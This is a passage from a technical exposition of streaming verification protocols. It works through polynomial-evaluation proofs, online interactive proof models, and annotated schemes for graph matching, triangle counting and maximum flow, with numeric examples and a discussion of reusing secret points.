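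During the stream, the verifier tracks the value of the data's low-degree extension at a secret point, as in the sum-check protocol. In the earlier example of four products with counts 1, 2, 3 and 0, the extension is $f(x,y) = 1 + 2x + y - 4xy$. If the secret point is $(3, 5)$ and arithmetic is modulo 11, the verifier stores $f(3,5) = -48 \equiv 7$.

After the stream, the retailer asks for the count of product 10, which is $f(1, 0)$.

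1. The verifier computes the line through $(1, 0)$ and $(3, 5)$. Modulo 11, its equation is $y = 8x + 3$. The verifier sends the prover this equation and the question.
2. On the line, $f$ is a polynomial in $x$ alone. Substituting $8x + 3$ for $y$ gives $1 + 2x + (8x + 3) - 4x(8x + 3)$, which equals $x^2 - 2x + 4$ modulo 11. The prover sends the three coefficients.
3. The verifier evaluates the prover's polynomial at its secret position, $x = 3$, and gets 7, which matches the stored value. It then evaluates the polynomial at $x = 1$ and outputs 3, the correct count.

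The line has eleven points, one for each $x$, and the prover learns from it that the secret point is one of them. The prover can also rule out $(1, 0)$, because a verifier that had picked $(1, 0)$ would already have the answer and would not need to ask. From the prover's view, the other ten points are equally likely, because the verifier chose its point uniformly and every point except $(1, 0)$ lies on exactly one line through $(1, 0)$.

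Suppose the prover wants the verifier to accept a count of 5. It needs a polynomial with the value 5 at $x = 1$, such as $-x^2 + 2x + 4$. This agrees with the true polynomial at $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but at $x = 3$ it gives 1 instead of 7, and the verifier rejects. Both polynomials have degree at most 2, so a false one can match the true one at no more than two of the ten possible positions, and the verifier accepts it with probability at most 2/10. In general, for an extension of total degree $d$ modulo a prime $p$, the bound is $d/(p-1)$.

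The verifier has to describe the line in a way that does not depend on where the secret point lies. If it told the prover to start at $(1, 0)$ and add $(2, 5)$, the prover could guess that the secret point was $(3, 5)$. The verifier also needs a new secret point for every question, as in the sum-check protocol. If it reused the point to ask about product 01, it would send the line $y = 5x + 1$, which crosses the first line at $(3, 5)$.

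For the retailer with a million products and the prime $2^{61} - 1$, the secret point has 20 coordinates, or about 1,220 random bits. The line reveals all but about 61 of them. Those are enough, because a false polynomial has degree at most 20 and passes with probability below $10^{-17}$. The retailer's summary and the company's reply each take 168 bytes, as in the sub-vector protocol, but a single question and answer replace that protocol's roughly 20 rounds. Even a customer who trusted the company would need two messages, to ask for the count and to receive it.

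For a list of bits, a much smaller prime is enough. With $2^{20}$ bits, a little over a million, the prime 61 keeps the error at 1/3. The verifier's memory and the prover's reply then take 126 bits each. For a list of roughly this length, the one-message scheme with 1,000 blocks needed about 12,000 bits of memory and 1,000 bits of annotation. The honest prover takes on the order of $n \log n$ steps, although just looking up the entry would take one.

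### Ranges, patterns, medians and neighbours

The protocol works for any question whose answer is the value of a polynomial, if the verifier can evaluate that polynomial at a secret point while reading the stream. Chakrabarti and colleagues use it for several other problems by changing the list in which the verifier looks up an entry.

Counting the items in a range can be treated as looking up one entry in a list. The list has an entry for every possible range, and each arriving item adds 1 to the entry for every range that contains it. A million products have about 500 billion ranges, so the verifier cannot update the entries one by one. But a short logical formula can express whether an item lies in a range, and the verifier can turn this formula into a polynomial by replacing "$a$ and $b$" with $ab$, "not $a$" with $1 - a$, and "$a$ or $b$" with $1 - (1-a)(1-b)$. When an item arrives,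 the verifier evaluates the polynomial with its secret point in place of the range and adds the result to its stored number. The time per item is proportional to the length of the formula.

Searching a text for a pattern works similarly. If the pattern has three symbols, the text 0110110 contains the windows 011, 110, 101, 011 and 110. The verifier treats each window as an item, so the number of times 110 occurs in the text is that item's count, here 2. It must remember the latest symbols to know the current window, so its memory grows with the length of the pattern. With a suitable polynomial, the text and the pattern can also contain wildcards, which match any symbol. An earlier protocol by Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler needed more than 1,000 rounds for this problem on a text of only $2^{17}$ symbols.

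The exact median takes three messages because the prover must first name it. For the stream 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 8, 8, 1 and the rank 4, the prover claims 5. The verifier then asks for two range counts at the same time, using a separate secret point for each. The counts must show that at least five items are 5 or larger and at most four are larger than 5. Both conditions hold, so the verifier accepts.

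In a nearest-neighbour problem, the stream consists of points in $d$-dimensional space, and the question is which of them is closest to a new point $z$. The prover names a point $y$. The verifier must check that $y$ occurred in the stream and that no other point was closer to $z$. Both checks count the points in a ball. The ball of radius zero around $y$ must contain at least one point, and the largest ball around $z$ that excludes $y$ must contain none. The verifier can track these counts in the same way as ranges, using a formula that decides whether a point lies in a ball. This assumes that the points lie on a grid and that distances are multiples of some small unit.

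Chakrabarti and colleagues were surprised that the protocol needs few resources even in many dimensions, because the usual methods for finding exact nearest neighbours need far more as the number of dimensions grows. A similar protocol checks that a plane separates red points from blue ones, a basic task in machine learning. The prover names the plane, and the verifier asks how many red points lie on the blue side and how many blue points lie on the red side. Both counts must be zero.

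The costs, up to constant factors, are as follows for a stream of $m$ items:

| Question | Messages | Communication and memory (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| A single count of at most $q$ | 2 | $\log n \cdot \log(q + \log n)$ |
| Items in a range, with a formula of length $S$ | 2 | $S \log(m + S)$ |
| Occurrences of a pattern of length $\ell$ | 2 | $\ell \log(m + \ell)$ |
| The median, or an item of any other rank | 3 | $\log n \cdot \log(m + \log n)$ |
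| Nearest neighbour in $d$ dimensions | 3 | Polynomial in $d$, $\log m$ and $\log n$ |

The median seems to require the third message. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove that two-message protocols of the known kinds need memory and communication totaling at least order $m^{1/4}$ when the range of possible values is large enough. Thaler's survey states that existing techniques cannot give a three-message protocol for the median with polylogarithmic memory and communication, but the protocol above is a counterexample.

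### Why public coins are not enough for a stream

In ordinary interactive proofs, the verifier gains little by hiding its coin tosses. Goldwasser and Sipser proved that any such proof with $k$ messages can be converted into one with $k + 2$ messages in which the verifier sends only coin tosses. Babai and Moran proved that any constant number of messages can be reduced to two. Both transformations increase the resources used at most polynomially.

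Neither result holds for streams. An ordinary verifier could check the count of product 10 with public coins. The prover would send its polynomial for any line through $(1, 0)$, and the verifier would then pick a random point on that line in full view of the prover and compute $f$ there from the data. Revealing the point is safe because the prover has already sent its polynomial. The retailer no longer has the data and knows $f$ at only one point, which it chose before it had a question. The line must therefore go through that point, and the retailer must hide the point's position on the line.

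The transformations of Goldwasser and Sipser and of Babai and Moran fail for the same reason. The new protocol requires the prover to send a message to Alice as well as to Bob, but Alice represents the verifier while it is still reading the data, before the conversation begins. The bound of Klauck and Prakash is correct for a verifier whose messages consist only of coin flips, so the complexity of looking up an entry is a fixed root of $n$ for any constant number of messages. Thaler notes that this covers the Arthur-Merlin streaming model of Gur and Raz. The complexity of INDEX in that model is therefore still at least order $\sqrt{n}$.

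### Online interactive proofs

To find out what a few messages can achieve, Chakrabarti and colleagues define three families of communication models. In all of them, Alice and Bob share coins that Merlin, the prover, cannot see. Bob and Merlin exchange $k$ messages, of which Merlin sends the last, and Alice sends Bob a single message. Nobody sends anything to Alice. The models differ in what Bob may use when he writes to Merlin:

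- In $\mathrm{OMA}^{[k]}$ (online Merlin-Arthur), he may use only the coins.
- In $\mathrm{OIP}^{[k]}$ (online interactive proof), he may also use his own input, such as the question.
- In $\mathrm{OIP}_+^{[k]}$, he may also use Alice's message, which can contain everything the verifier remembers about the data.

A problem is easy in a model if its cost there is polylogarithmic. The models concern yes-or-no problems, and Merlin only has to be able to prove the answer "yes". For every constant $k$, a problem is easy in $\mathrm{OMA}^{[k]}$ only if Alice could solve it cheaply by sending Bob one message without any help from Merlin. The OIP models become more powerful up to the fourth level and then stop:

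| Messages | Equally powerful model | Problem that becomes easy | Cost at the level below | Cost at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alice sends Bob one message, no Merlin | – | – | – |
| 2 | Bob asks Alice a question and she answers, no Merlin | INDEX | At least $\sqrt{n}$ | $\log n \log\log n$ |
| 3 | Merlin sends a message, then Bob asks Alice and she answers | Showing that two sets intersect | At least $\sqrt{n}$ | $\log^2 n$ |
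| 4 or more | Arthur-Merlin communication | A problem devised by Klauck | At least $n^{1/12}$ | $\log n \log\log n$ |

"Equally powerful" means that the same problems are easy in both models. The figures in the table omit constant factors. Klauck's problem is defined only for some pairs of inputs, and Chakrabarti and colleagues know of no problem defined for all inputs that separates the third level from the fourth.

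The polynomial evaluation protocol explains the second level. Suppose Alice and Bob have a protocol in which Bob asks Alice a question of $C$ bits and she answers. Alice can list her answers to all $2^C$ possible questions. In the online model Bob cannot ask her, but he can look up the entry he needs with Merlin's help. The number of bits needed for a lookup is roughly the logarithm of the list's length, so the total communication is at most of order $C^2$. At the third level, Merlin can first name an element common to both sets. Bob checks that it is in his set and then looks it up in Alice's.

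In *Arthur-Merlin communication*, or AM, the coins are public. Merlin sees them and sends a message to both Alice and Bob, who each decide whether to accept it. An online protocol can imitate this with four messages. Bob sends Merlin the coins, and Merlin replies with his message. Bob still needs to know whether Alice would accept. Her decision depends only on her input, the coins and Merlin's message, so Bob can use two more messages to look it up in a list of her decisions.

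Online protocols with a larger constant number of messages are no more powerful than those with four, up to polynomial factors. AM allows Merlin to send messages to Alice, so the methods of Goldwasser and Sipser and of Babai and Moran work again. They turn any online protocol with a constant number of messages into an AM protocol, which can then be turned into an online protocol with four messages.

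### Why totals still need more messages

Looking up an entry takes exponentially less memory and communication when the verifier can ask the prover about it. Verifying totals such as $F_2$ does not become exponentially easier, at least in the known kinds of protocol with two or three messages. The lower bounds again come from set disjointness, which any protocol for $F_2$ can be used to solve.

Alice and Bob can simulate a two-message protocol in $\mathrm{OIP}^{[2]}$ without Merlin. Bob draws several sets of coins that fit his message to Merlin and sends them to Alice. She replies with the verifier's memory for each set, and Bob tries all of Merlin's possible replies. This takes on the order of $hv$ bits of communication. Without Merlin, disjointness takes order $n$ bits however many messages Alice and Bob exchange, so a two-message protocol for it needs $h+v$ to be at least order $\sqrt{n}$,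 which is no better than a one-message scheme.

With three messages, Merlin speaks first, and Alice and Bob can replace only the rest of the conversation. What remains is a Merlin-Arthur protocol with at most $h$ bits from Merlin and on the order of $hv$ bits between Alice and Bob. Klauck's bound for disjointness states that the product of these two numbers must be at least of order $n$. Hence

$$h^2 v = \Omega(n),$$

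and the cost is at least of order $n^{1/3}$. A protocol by Aaronson and Wigderson achieves this up to a logarithmic factor.

The same bound applies to $F_2$, the higher moments and the number of distinct items. For $F_2$, the three-message version of the sum-check protocol already uses about $n^{1/3}$ numbers, so letting the verifier's message depend on its part of the input cannot improve it by more than logarithmic factors. No useful lower bound is known for even this restricted kind of protocol with four or more messages. Such a bound would also apply to AM, for which nobody has found a nontrivial lower bound despite long efforts.

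A streaming verifier, however, does not have to follow the OIP rules. It has read all the data before it sends its first message, so that message may depend on everything in its memory. This corresponds to $\mathrm{OIP}_+$. The proof for two messages does not apply to $\mathrm{OIP}_+$ because Bob's message may depend on what Alice sent him, so he can no longer choose suitable coins before hearing from her.

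The extra freedom can exponentially reduce the number of bits a protocol needs. Suppose the stream contains a list $A$ followed by a list $B$, and each entry is a position in the other list. The first entry of $A$ gives a position in $B$, the entry there gives a position in $A$, and the verifier has to report the entry of $A$ at that position. It can remember the first entry of $A$, store the right entry of $B$ when it arrives, and use the polynomial evaluation protocol to look up the final entry in $A$. This takes two messages and about $\log^2 n$ bits. In $\mathrm{OIP}^{[2]}$ the problem requires at least on the order of $\sqrt{n/\log n}$ bits, because Bob has to write to Merlin before Alice has told him where to start.

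All the streaming protocols known to Chakrabarti and colleagues fit the OIP models, so lower bounds for these models show the limits of existing techniques. A verifier whose questions depend on the data might still be able to check $F_2$ in two or three messages with little memory and communication. Ruling this out would require a lower bound for $\mathrm{OIP}_+$. Chakrabarti and colleagues could not find a specific problem that requires more than order $\log n$ communication in $\mathrm{OIP}_+^{[2]}$. Thaler also lists finding such a problem as an open question, with disjointness as a candidate.

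No such bound seems to have appeared since. In *A Hierarchy of Constant Communication Complexity*, Ambainis, Klauck and Lim (2025) return to all three families of models, but classify them by which problems have constant cost as the input grows. This only separates constant costs from growing ones, so it does not determine whether any specific problem has a cost above order $\log n$ in $\mathrm{OIP}_+^{[2]}$.

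## Graph problems and sparse data

The counts and totals in the previous sections depend only on how often each item occurs. In a *graph stream*, each item is an *edge*, a link between two of $n$ *vertices*, such as a friendship between two members of a social network. The answer to a question about a graph depends on how its edges connect, and related edges can arrive far apart. For example, the first and last edges in the stream may belong to the same triangle (three vertices with an edge between each pair), and the verifier cannot tell which edges it should remember until the last one arrives.

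Many graph problems require memory of order $n^2$ without a prover, enough to store the whole graph. A graph with a million vertices has about 500 billion possible edges, so storing one bit for each takes over 60 gigabytes. To see why shortest paths are hard, suppose the stream ends by attaching a new vertex $a$ to vertex $i$ and a new vertex $b$ to vertex $j$. The shortest path from $a$ to $b$ then has three edges if the graph contains the edge between $i$ and $j$, and otherwise it is longer or does not exist. Finding it therefore reveals one bit from a list of about $n^2/2$ bits, which is the INDEX problem again. Every online scheme for shortest paths thus needs $hv = \Omega(n^2)$, and the same bound holds for counting triangles and for finding maximum matchings.

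A *semi-streaming* algorithm uses memory of order $n$, up to powers of $\log n$, so it can store a few numbers for each vertex but not one for each edge. In *Semi-Streaming Algorithms for Annotated Graph Streams*, Thaler extends the term to schemes whose annotation and memory both stay within this limit. For problems with the $n^2$ bound, the sum of annotation and memory cannot be much less than order $n$ in any scheme.

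### Proving that no larger matching exists

In *Streaming Graph Computations with a Helpful Advisor*, Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler describe two general ways to build graph schemes. In one, the prover supplies a certificate that the verifier can check against a fingerprint of the edges. An example is maximum matching, the problem of finding the size of the largest *matching*, which is a set of edges that share no vertices.

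In a graph with six vertices and the edges 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 4–5, 4–6 and 5–6, the edges 1–2 and 4–5 form a matching of size 2. To prove that no matching is larger, the prover names a set $U$ of vertices to remove, in this case just vertex 1. Removing it leaves the pieces {2}, {3} and {4, 5, 6}, each with an odd number of vertices. In any matching, each odd piece has at least one vertex that is not matched within the piece, so that vertex is either matched to a vertex in $U$ or unmatched. Since there are three odd pieces and $U$ has only one vertex, at least two vertices are unmatched, and a matching can have at most $(6-2)/2 = 2$ edges.

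In general, if removing $U$ leaves $\mathrm{odd}(U)$ odd pieces, no matching has more than

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(n + |U| - \mathrm{odd}(U)\bigr)$$

edges. The *Tutte-Berge formula* states that for some $U$ this bound equals the size of the largest matching, so an honest prover can always find a certificate.

The verifier keeps a fingerprint of all the edges in the stream. Afterwards the prover sends:

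1. The matching, then its vertices in numerical order, then all the other edges of the graph. Any repeated vertex shows up in the ordered list. The matching and the other edges must together have the same fingerprint as the stream, which confirms that the matching contains only real edges.
2. The set $U$ and the pieces, each with its vertices and edges. The verifier checks that every piece is connected and that $U$ and the pieces together contain each vertex exactly once. It also counts the odd pieces.
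3. All the edges again, with a label at each end that indicates whether that vertex is in $U$. The edges that touch $U$ and the edges inside the pieces must together have the same fingerprint as the stream, so no edge can run between two pieces.

A cheating prover might claim that the largest matching has size 1. It would have to pretend that removing vertex 1 leaves five isolated vertices, since $(6 + 1 - 5)/2 = 1$. It could try to hide the edges 4–5 and 4–6 by labelling vertex 4 as a member of $U$ on those two edges only. To prevent this, the protocol requires the prover to first list every vertex once, with its label and its number of edges. From this list the verifier computes the fingerprint the replayed labels should have. Vertex 4 should appear three times with the label "not in $U$" but appears only once with it, so the replay's fingerprint almost certainly differs from the expected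 one.

For a graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges, the annotation takes on the order of $m$ machine words, and the verifier needs only a constant number of words of memory. In a dense graph, where $m$ is of order $n^2$, the product of annotation length and verifier memory is the lowest possible up to logarithmic factors.

Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler apply the same idea to linear programs, which optimise a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Every linear program has a *dual* program whose solutions each bound the original's best value, and the two programs have the same best value. The prover sends a solution to each, and the verifier checks that both satisfy their constraints and have equal values. This gives schemes with annotation of order $m$ for the shortest path between two vertices, the maximum flow through a network and the minimum cut.

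### Running an algorithm on the prover's memory

The other method of Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler turns any deterministic algorithm into a scheme, which avoids designing a separate check for every problem. The verifier runs the algorithm, but the prover stores the algorithm's memory and supplies each cell's contents when the verifier needs them. The verifier uses a *memory checker*, a technique due to Blum and others, to confirm that every read returns the last value written to that cell.

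Each record in memory consists of an address, a value and the time of writing. Whenever the verifier uses a cell, it reads the cell's record and then writes a new one with the current time, even if the value stays the same. It keeps one fingerprint of all the records written and another of all the records read. At the end it reads every cell once more. If the prover is honest, the verifier has then read each record exactly once, so the two fingerprints match.

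This gives a scheme for the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of edges that connects all the vertices with the lowest total weight. The prover names a tree. The verifier runs an algorithm that counts the tree's edges, checks that they connect all the vertices, and confirms that no other spanning tree weighs less. The algorithm checks connectivity by exploring the tree from vertex 1 and marking every vertex it reaches.

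Suppose the algorithm marks vertex 4 at step 7. The verifier reads the record (4, unmarked, 0) and writes (4, marked, 7). If the algorithm looks at vertex 4 again at step 12, an honest prover returns (4, marked, 7). A cheating prover might return the old record (4, unmarked, 0), so that the algorithm counts vertex 4 twice and misses another vertex that the tree doesn't reach. But the verifier wrote that record only once and has now read it twice, so the fingerprints differ. The verifier also rejects any record whose time is not earlier than the current step. Otherwise the prover could return a value that the algorithm had not yet written.

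If the algorithm takes $t(m, n)$ steps on a graph with $m$ edges and $n$ vertices, the annotation takes on the order of

$$m + t(m, n)$$

machine words. The first term covers loading the graph into memory, where a fingerprint confirms that it matches the stream. The verifier again needs only a constant number of words. Checking a spanning tree takes linear time, so its annotation is of order $m$. Simulating Dijkstra's algorithm gives all shortest paths from one vertex with an annotation of order $m + n \log n$, and the Floyd-Warshall algorithm gives the shortest paths between all pairs with one of order $n^3$.

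Since the prover can supply the answer, the verifier only has to simulate an algorithm that checks it, and checking an answer is often much faster than finding it. Simulation is not always the best choice, however. For the diameter, the largest distance between any two vertices, a randomised check of matrix products reduces the annotation from order $n^3$ to order $n^2 \log n$. Simulation also always requires an annotation at least as long as the graph, and Cormode, Mitzenmacher and Thaler found no generic way to shorten it by giving the verifier more memory.

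### Triangles and matchings without replaying the graph

Chakrabarti and colleagues' scheme for counting triangles avoided a full replay, but the product of its annotation size and memory was of order $n^3$, so the two could not both be below about $n^{3/2}$. Thaler reduced both to order $n \log n$ by counting each triangle when its last edge arrives.

An edge between $u$ and $v$ completes one triangle for every vertex that already has edges to both. Let $E_u(X)$ be the polynomial that equals 1 at the current neighbours of $u$ and 0 at all other vertices, and let $g(X)$ be the sum, over all edges in the stream, of the product $E_u(X)E_v(X)$ just before the edge between $u$ and $v$ arrives. Then $g(1) + \dots + g(n)$ is the number of triangles, and $g$ has degree at most $2n - 2$. The prover sends $g$, and the verifier checks it at a secret point $r$, storing only $E_u(r)$ for every vertex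 $u$ and a running total for $g(r)$.

With four vertices and $r = 5$, a new neighbour 1, 2, 3 or 4 changes a vertex's value by −1, 4, −6 or 4, respectively. Each change is the value at 5 of the cubic polynomial that equals 1 at that neighbour and 0 at the other three vertices.

| Arriving edge | Added to the total | Values after the update |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0 · 0 = 0 | $E_1 = 4$, $E_2 = -1$ |
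| 2–3 | −1 · 0 = 0 | $E_2 = -7$, $E_3 = 4$ |
| 1–3 | 4 · 4 = 16 | $E_1 = -2$, $E_3 = 3$ |
| 3–4 | 3 · 0 = 0 | $E_3 = 7$, $E_4 = -6$ |
| 2–4 | −7 · −6 = 42 | $E_2 = -3$, $E_4 = -2$ |

The total is 58, which is also the value of an honest prover's polynomial at $X = 5$. At the four vertices, that polynomial has the values 0, 1, 1 and 0, which add up to two triangles.

If the same edges arrive in reverse order, the verifier's total is 24, although the graph still has two triangles. In earlier protocols of this kind, the verifier's final state did not depend on the order of the items. Thaler conjectures that every semi-streaming scheme for triangles needs a verifier whose state does depend on the order.

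For a million vertices and the prime $2^{61} - 1$, the vertex values take 8 megabytes and the annotation takes 16. The verifier accepts a false count with probability below one in a trillion. The earlier scheme would need gigabytes of annotation and gigabytes of memory.

Thaler's matching scheme also uses about $n \log n$ annotation and about $n \log n$ memory. The earlier scheme replayed every edge to show that none runs between two pieces. In Thaler's scheme, the verifier stores a label for each vertex that identifies its piece, and the prover uses a single polynomial to prove that the number of edges between vertices with different labels is zero.

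Thaler conjectured that for both problems, memory well below $n$ would require an annotation of order $n^2$. Chakrabarti and Ghosh disproved this in 2019 by splitting each vertex number into two coordinates, much as the earlier schemes arrange a list of counts in a grid. In *Streaming Verification for Graph Problems*, they and Thaler combined this with order-dependent totals. The schemes for triangles now include the following, where $ts = n$ and the costs omit logarithmic factors:

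| Year | Annotation | Memory | Lowest possible product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $n^2$ | 1 | Yes |
| 2009 | $x$ | $n^3/x$ | No |
| 2014 | $n$ | $n$ | Yes |
| 2019 | $t^3$ | $s^2$ | No |
| 2020 | $nt^2$ | $s$ | Unknown |
| 2020 | $t$ | $ns$ | Yes |

If the graph has a million vertices and the verifier can store 100,000 numbers, the 2019 scheme for triangles needs an annotation of about 32 billion numbers, while the 2020 scheme needs 100 million. The lower bound is about 10 million. The scheme in the last row suits a verifier with plenty of memory and a slow connection to the prover.

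For matchings with memory below $n$, the 2020 scheme reaches the lower bound, with annotation $nt$ and memory $s$. It replaces the stored labels with two counts. In the six-vertex example, removing vertex 1 leaves three edges, and the three remaining pieces contain 0, 0 and 3 edges. Both totals are 3, so no edge runs between pieces. The verifier can process one piece at a time and reuse its memory for the next.

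If the prover and verifier can exchange several messages, the $n^2$ bound on the product no longer applies. *Streaming Verification of Graph Properties* (2016) shows that a constant number of rounds gives polynomially lower communication and memory for matching. The same paper reduces both to order $\log^2 n$ for triangles, using about $\log n$ rounds.

### Where a prover saves almost nothing

A graph is *connected* if there is a path between any two vertices, and *bipartite* if its vertices form two groups with no edge inside either group. A semi-streaming algorithm can decide both properties without a prover, even in a stream where each arrival of an edge toggles it, so that a second arrival deletes it. Thaler proves that online schemes for this kind of stream satisfy

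$$(h + n) \cdot v = \Omega(n^2).$$

Annotation and memory together must therefore be at least of order $n$, which is smaller than the memory the verifier would need without a prover by at most a factor of a power of $\log n$. A prover may still let the verifier use less memory, but only with a much longer annotation. For example, memory of order $\sqrt{n}$ requires an annotation of at least order $n^{3/2}$.

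The proof uses a connectivity scheme to solve INDEX. Alice turns her list of about $n^2/2$ bits into a graph, with one possible edge for each bit, and adds a hub joined to every vertex. Bob wants to know whether the edge between $u$ and $v$ is present. Merlin sends him a list of all the edges at $u$, and Bob toggles every edge on it. If the list is correct, this deletes all the edges at $u$, which disconnects the graph. If the list is wrong anywhere, $u$ keeps or gains at least one edge, and the graph stays connected through the hub. A proof that the graph is now disconnected therefore confirms the list, and Bob can read his answer from the list. Merlin's list adds $n$ bits to the annotation, which explains the term $h + n$.

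The theorem does not cover streams that only insert edges, or streams in which each update is labeled as an insertion or a deletion. Thaler conjectures that a total cost well below $n$ is impossible for these streams too.

### Few items from a huge universe

In most of the schemes so far, the proof length and the verifier's memory depend on the number of *possible* items, which is wasteful when only a few of them occur. For IPv6 addresses, the verifier would have to store a number for each of the $2^{64}$ columns of a square grid. If the stream contains only a billion different addresses, the verifier could store all of them in 16 gigabytes.

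In *Annotations for Sparse Data Streams*, Chakrabarti and colleagues give schemes whose annotation length and memory depend mainly on $m$, here the number of different items that occur. To check how many times one item occurs, $x \log n$ bits of annotation and $y \log n$ bits of memory are enough, for any $x$ and $y$ with $xy \geq m$. For the billion addresses, setting $x$ and $y$ equal makes each about half a megabyte, up to a constant factor.

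The prover renames the items with smaller numbers, as described earlier, and the verifier then uses an ordinary scheme. For $F_2$, the verifier must also check that no two items receive the same new number. Items with counts 3 and 4 should contribute $9 + 16 = 25$, but if they shared a number they would contribute $7^2 = 49$. Because of this check, totals require more annotation or memory than single counts. For frequency moments, the annotation is about $m/\sqrt{v}$ with memory $v$. When the two are equal, each is about $m^{2/3}$, which is a million numbers for the billion addresses. If counts can become negative, collisions may go undetected, and the schemes then need public coins as well.

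The same approach works for graphs with few edges. For a graph with $n$ vertices and $m$ edges, counting triangles with memory $v$ used to require an annotation of length about $mn/\sqrt{v}$. *Streaming Verification for Graph Problems* later reduced this to $m + n^2/v$. With a million vertices, ten million edges and memory for 100,000 numbers, the annotation shrinks from about 32 billion numbers to 20 million.

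A prover can be useless when the data is extremely sparse. Chakrabarti and colleagues prove this for INDEX on a list of $n$ bits, of which only about $\log n$ are 1s. This version of INDEX was the first problem shown not to have a smooth tradeoff between annotation and memory.

The lower bound comes from hiding an ordinary list inside a sparse one. Cut the ordinary list into $m$ chunks of $\log_2(n/m)$ bits, and replace each chunk with a block of $n/m$ bits in which the position of a single 1 encodes the chunk. For instance, the chunks 10, 01 and 11 become 0010, 0100 and 0001. If Bob wants a bit of the second chunk, Merlin tells him that the chunk is 01, and Bob uses the sparse scheme to confirm that the second position of the second block contains a 1. The ordinary list has $m \log_2(n/m)$ bits, and Merlin's message is $\log_2(n/m)$ bits longer than the sparse scheme's annotation, so the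 INDEX bound gives

$$\bigl(h + \log(n/m)\bigr) \cdot v = \Omega\bigl(m \log(n/m)\bigr).$$

When $m$ is about $\log n$, the verifier needs memory of order $\log n$ if the annotation is much shorter than $\log n$. That much memory is enough to solve the problem without a prover, because a random summary with a few bits per item can answer such questions with bounded error. A longer annotation uses at least as many bits as the memory it is meant to save.

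### Maximum flow from one number per vertex

Thaler also asked whether shortest paths, the diameter and maximum flow in general graphs have schemes whose annotation length and memory add up to well below $n^2$. For a shortest path of $K$ edges in an unweighted graph, Chakrabarti and Ghosh gave a scheme with an annotation of about $Kn$ and memory of order $n$. This total is well below $n^2$ only if the path is fairly short.

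*Rounded Potentials Certify Exact Maximum Flow*, a preprint by Ohad Trabelsi of the University of Haifa dated 15 November 2026, gives a positive answer for maximum flow. It considers directed networks with a source $s$, a sink $t$ and whole-number capacities of at most $W$. The usual certificate consists of a flow and a *cut*, a division of the vertices that separates $s$ from $t$. No flow can exceed the total capacity of the edges that cross the cut from the source's side, so a flow that equals this capacity is the largest possible. The cut takes one bit per vertex, but the flow takes a number for each edge.

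Trabelsi's certificate replaces both with a single number $y_v$, called a *potential*, for each vertex. The flow along an edge from $u$ to $v$ is its capacity times $y_u - y_v$, with differences below 0 counted as 0 and those above 1 counted as 1. Suppose the edges from $s$ to $a$ and from $s$ to $b$ have capacity 1, and those from $a$ to $t$ and from $b$ to $t$ have capacity 2. If the potentials are 5.5 for $s$, 0.5 for $a$ and $b$, and 0 for $t$, the first two edges are full and the other two are half full, so one unit flows through each of $a$ and $b$, for a total of 2.

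The potentials also define the cut, with vertices of potential at least $n$ on the source's side and those of potential at most $n - 1$ on the other. Every edge leaving the source's side is therefore full, and every edge entering it is empty.

Exact potentials can require fractions with exponentially large denominators, so the prover rounds them to multiples of $1/(16n^2W)$. The flow into a vertex may then differ slightly from the flow out of it, and the verifier allows an error of at most $1/(8n)$ at each vertex. These errors add up to at most $1/8$ across any cut, so if the claimed flow is $p$, every cut must have a capacity above $p - 1$, and therefore at least $p$, because capacities are whole numbers. By the same argument, the cut defined by the potentials has capacity exactly $p$. The smallest cut capacity always equals the largest flow, so $p$ is correct.

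During the stream, an online verifier keeps two numbers for each vertex, which summarise its incoming and outgoing capacities at a secret point. The prover then sends the potentials and a polynomial whose values at $1, \dots, n$ are the net outflows of the vertices. The verifier checks the polynomial at its secret point and compares every outflow with its target. Checking only the sum of the outflows, as in Thaler's matching scheme, would not be enough, because that sum is always zero, even if flow disappears at one vertex and reappears at another.

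The annotation and the memory each take on the order of $n \log(nW)$ bits. For a million vertices and capacities up to 1,000, the annotation takes about 30 megabytes, whereas listing the flow on every edge of a dense network could take terabytes. Trabelsi also shows that the product $hv$ must be of order at least $n^2$, because a maximum-flow scheme can decide whether a bipartite graph has a matching that covers every vertex. The scheme is therefore optimal up to logarithmic factors.

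The paper is a preprint and has not yet passed peer review. Its author states that he developed the ideas and the text jointly with ChatGPT and Claude, and that he takes full responsibility for them. The argument that a false value cannot pass is short enough to check by hand, while the proof that suitable potentials always exist is longer and relies on classical results about minimum-energy flows. The paper also claims a full tradeoff, with annotation of about $n^2/\ell$ and memory of about $\ell$ for any $\ell$ up to $n$, but only sketches the proof in a remark.

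## Repeated questions, cryptographic assumptions and privacy

The retailer will probably want to ask more than one question about its sales. In both the sum-check and polynomial evaluation protocols, it relies on the value of the data's low-degree extension at one secret point. *Verifiable Computation with Massively Parallel Interactive Proofs* (2012) describes this value as a single random symbol of an error-correcting encoding of the data. Each conversation reveals something about which symbol the retailer kept, and the retailer cannot compute another after discarding the data.

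### How a second question breaks the protocol

In the earlier example with the counts 1, 2, 3 and 0, the verifier might ask about product 10 and then about product 01 using the same secret point, $(3, 5)$. The two lines it sends cross at that point, so the prover then knows where the verifier will check its second answer.

Modulo 11, the true polynomial on the second line, $y = 5x + 1$, is $2x^2 + 3x + 2$. Its value at $x = 0$ is 2, the correct count. The prover can add any multiple of $x - 3$ without changing the value at $x = 3$. If it adds $5(x - 3)$, it gets $2x^2 + 8x + 9$, which still equals the stored value, 7, at $x = 3$. The verifier accepts and outputs 9. The prover can produce any other false count by adding a different multiple. A larger prime does not help, because the prover no longer has to guess anything.

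A sum-check reveals every coordinate of the secret point except the last, which is also enough to let the prover cheat if the point is reused. Cormode and colleagues point out that several sum-checks can share a secret point if they run side by side, because in each round the prover must send its polynomials for all the questions before it learns the next coordinate. The retailer must therefore know all its questions before the first round, so it cannot follow up on an answer. In the polynomial evaluation protocol, even simultaneous questions are unsafe, since the prover receives two lines at once and can find the secret point where they intersect.

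### One secret for each question

The simplest solution is to pick an independent secret point for each question the retailer expects to ask. Each copy takes $\log_2 n + 1$ numbers. For a million products and the prime $2^{61} - 1$, that is 168 bytes, so a thousand questions need 168 kilobytes. The complete list of counts takes about 5 megabytes at five bytes each, so a retailer that expects more than about 30,000 questions would use less memory by storing the counts. More copies also mean more work during the upload, because every sale updates every copy, and the retailer must fix the number of questions before the first sale.

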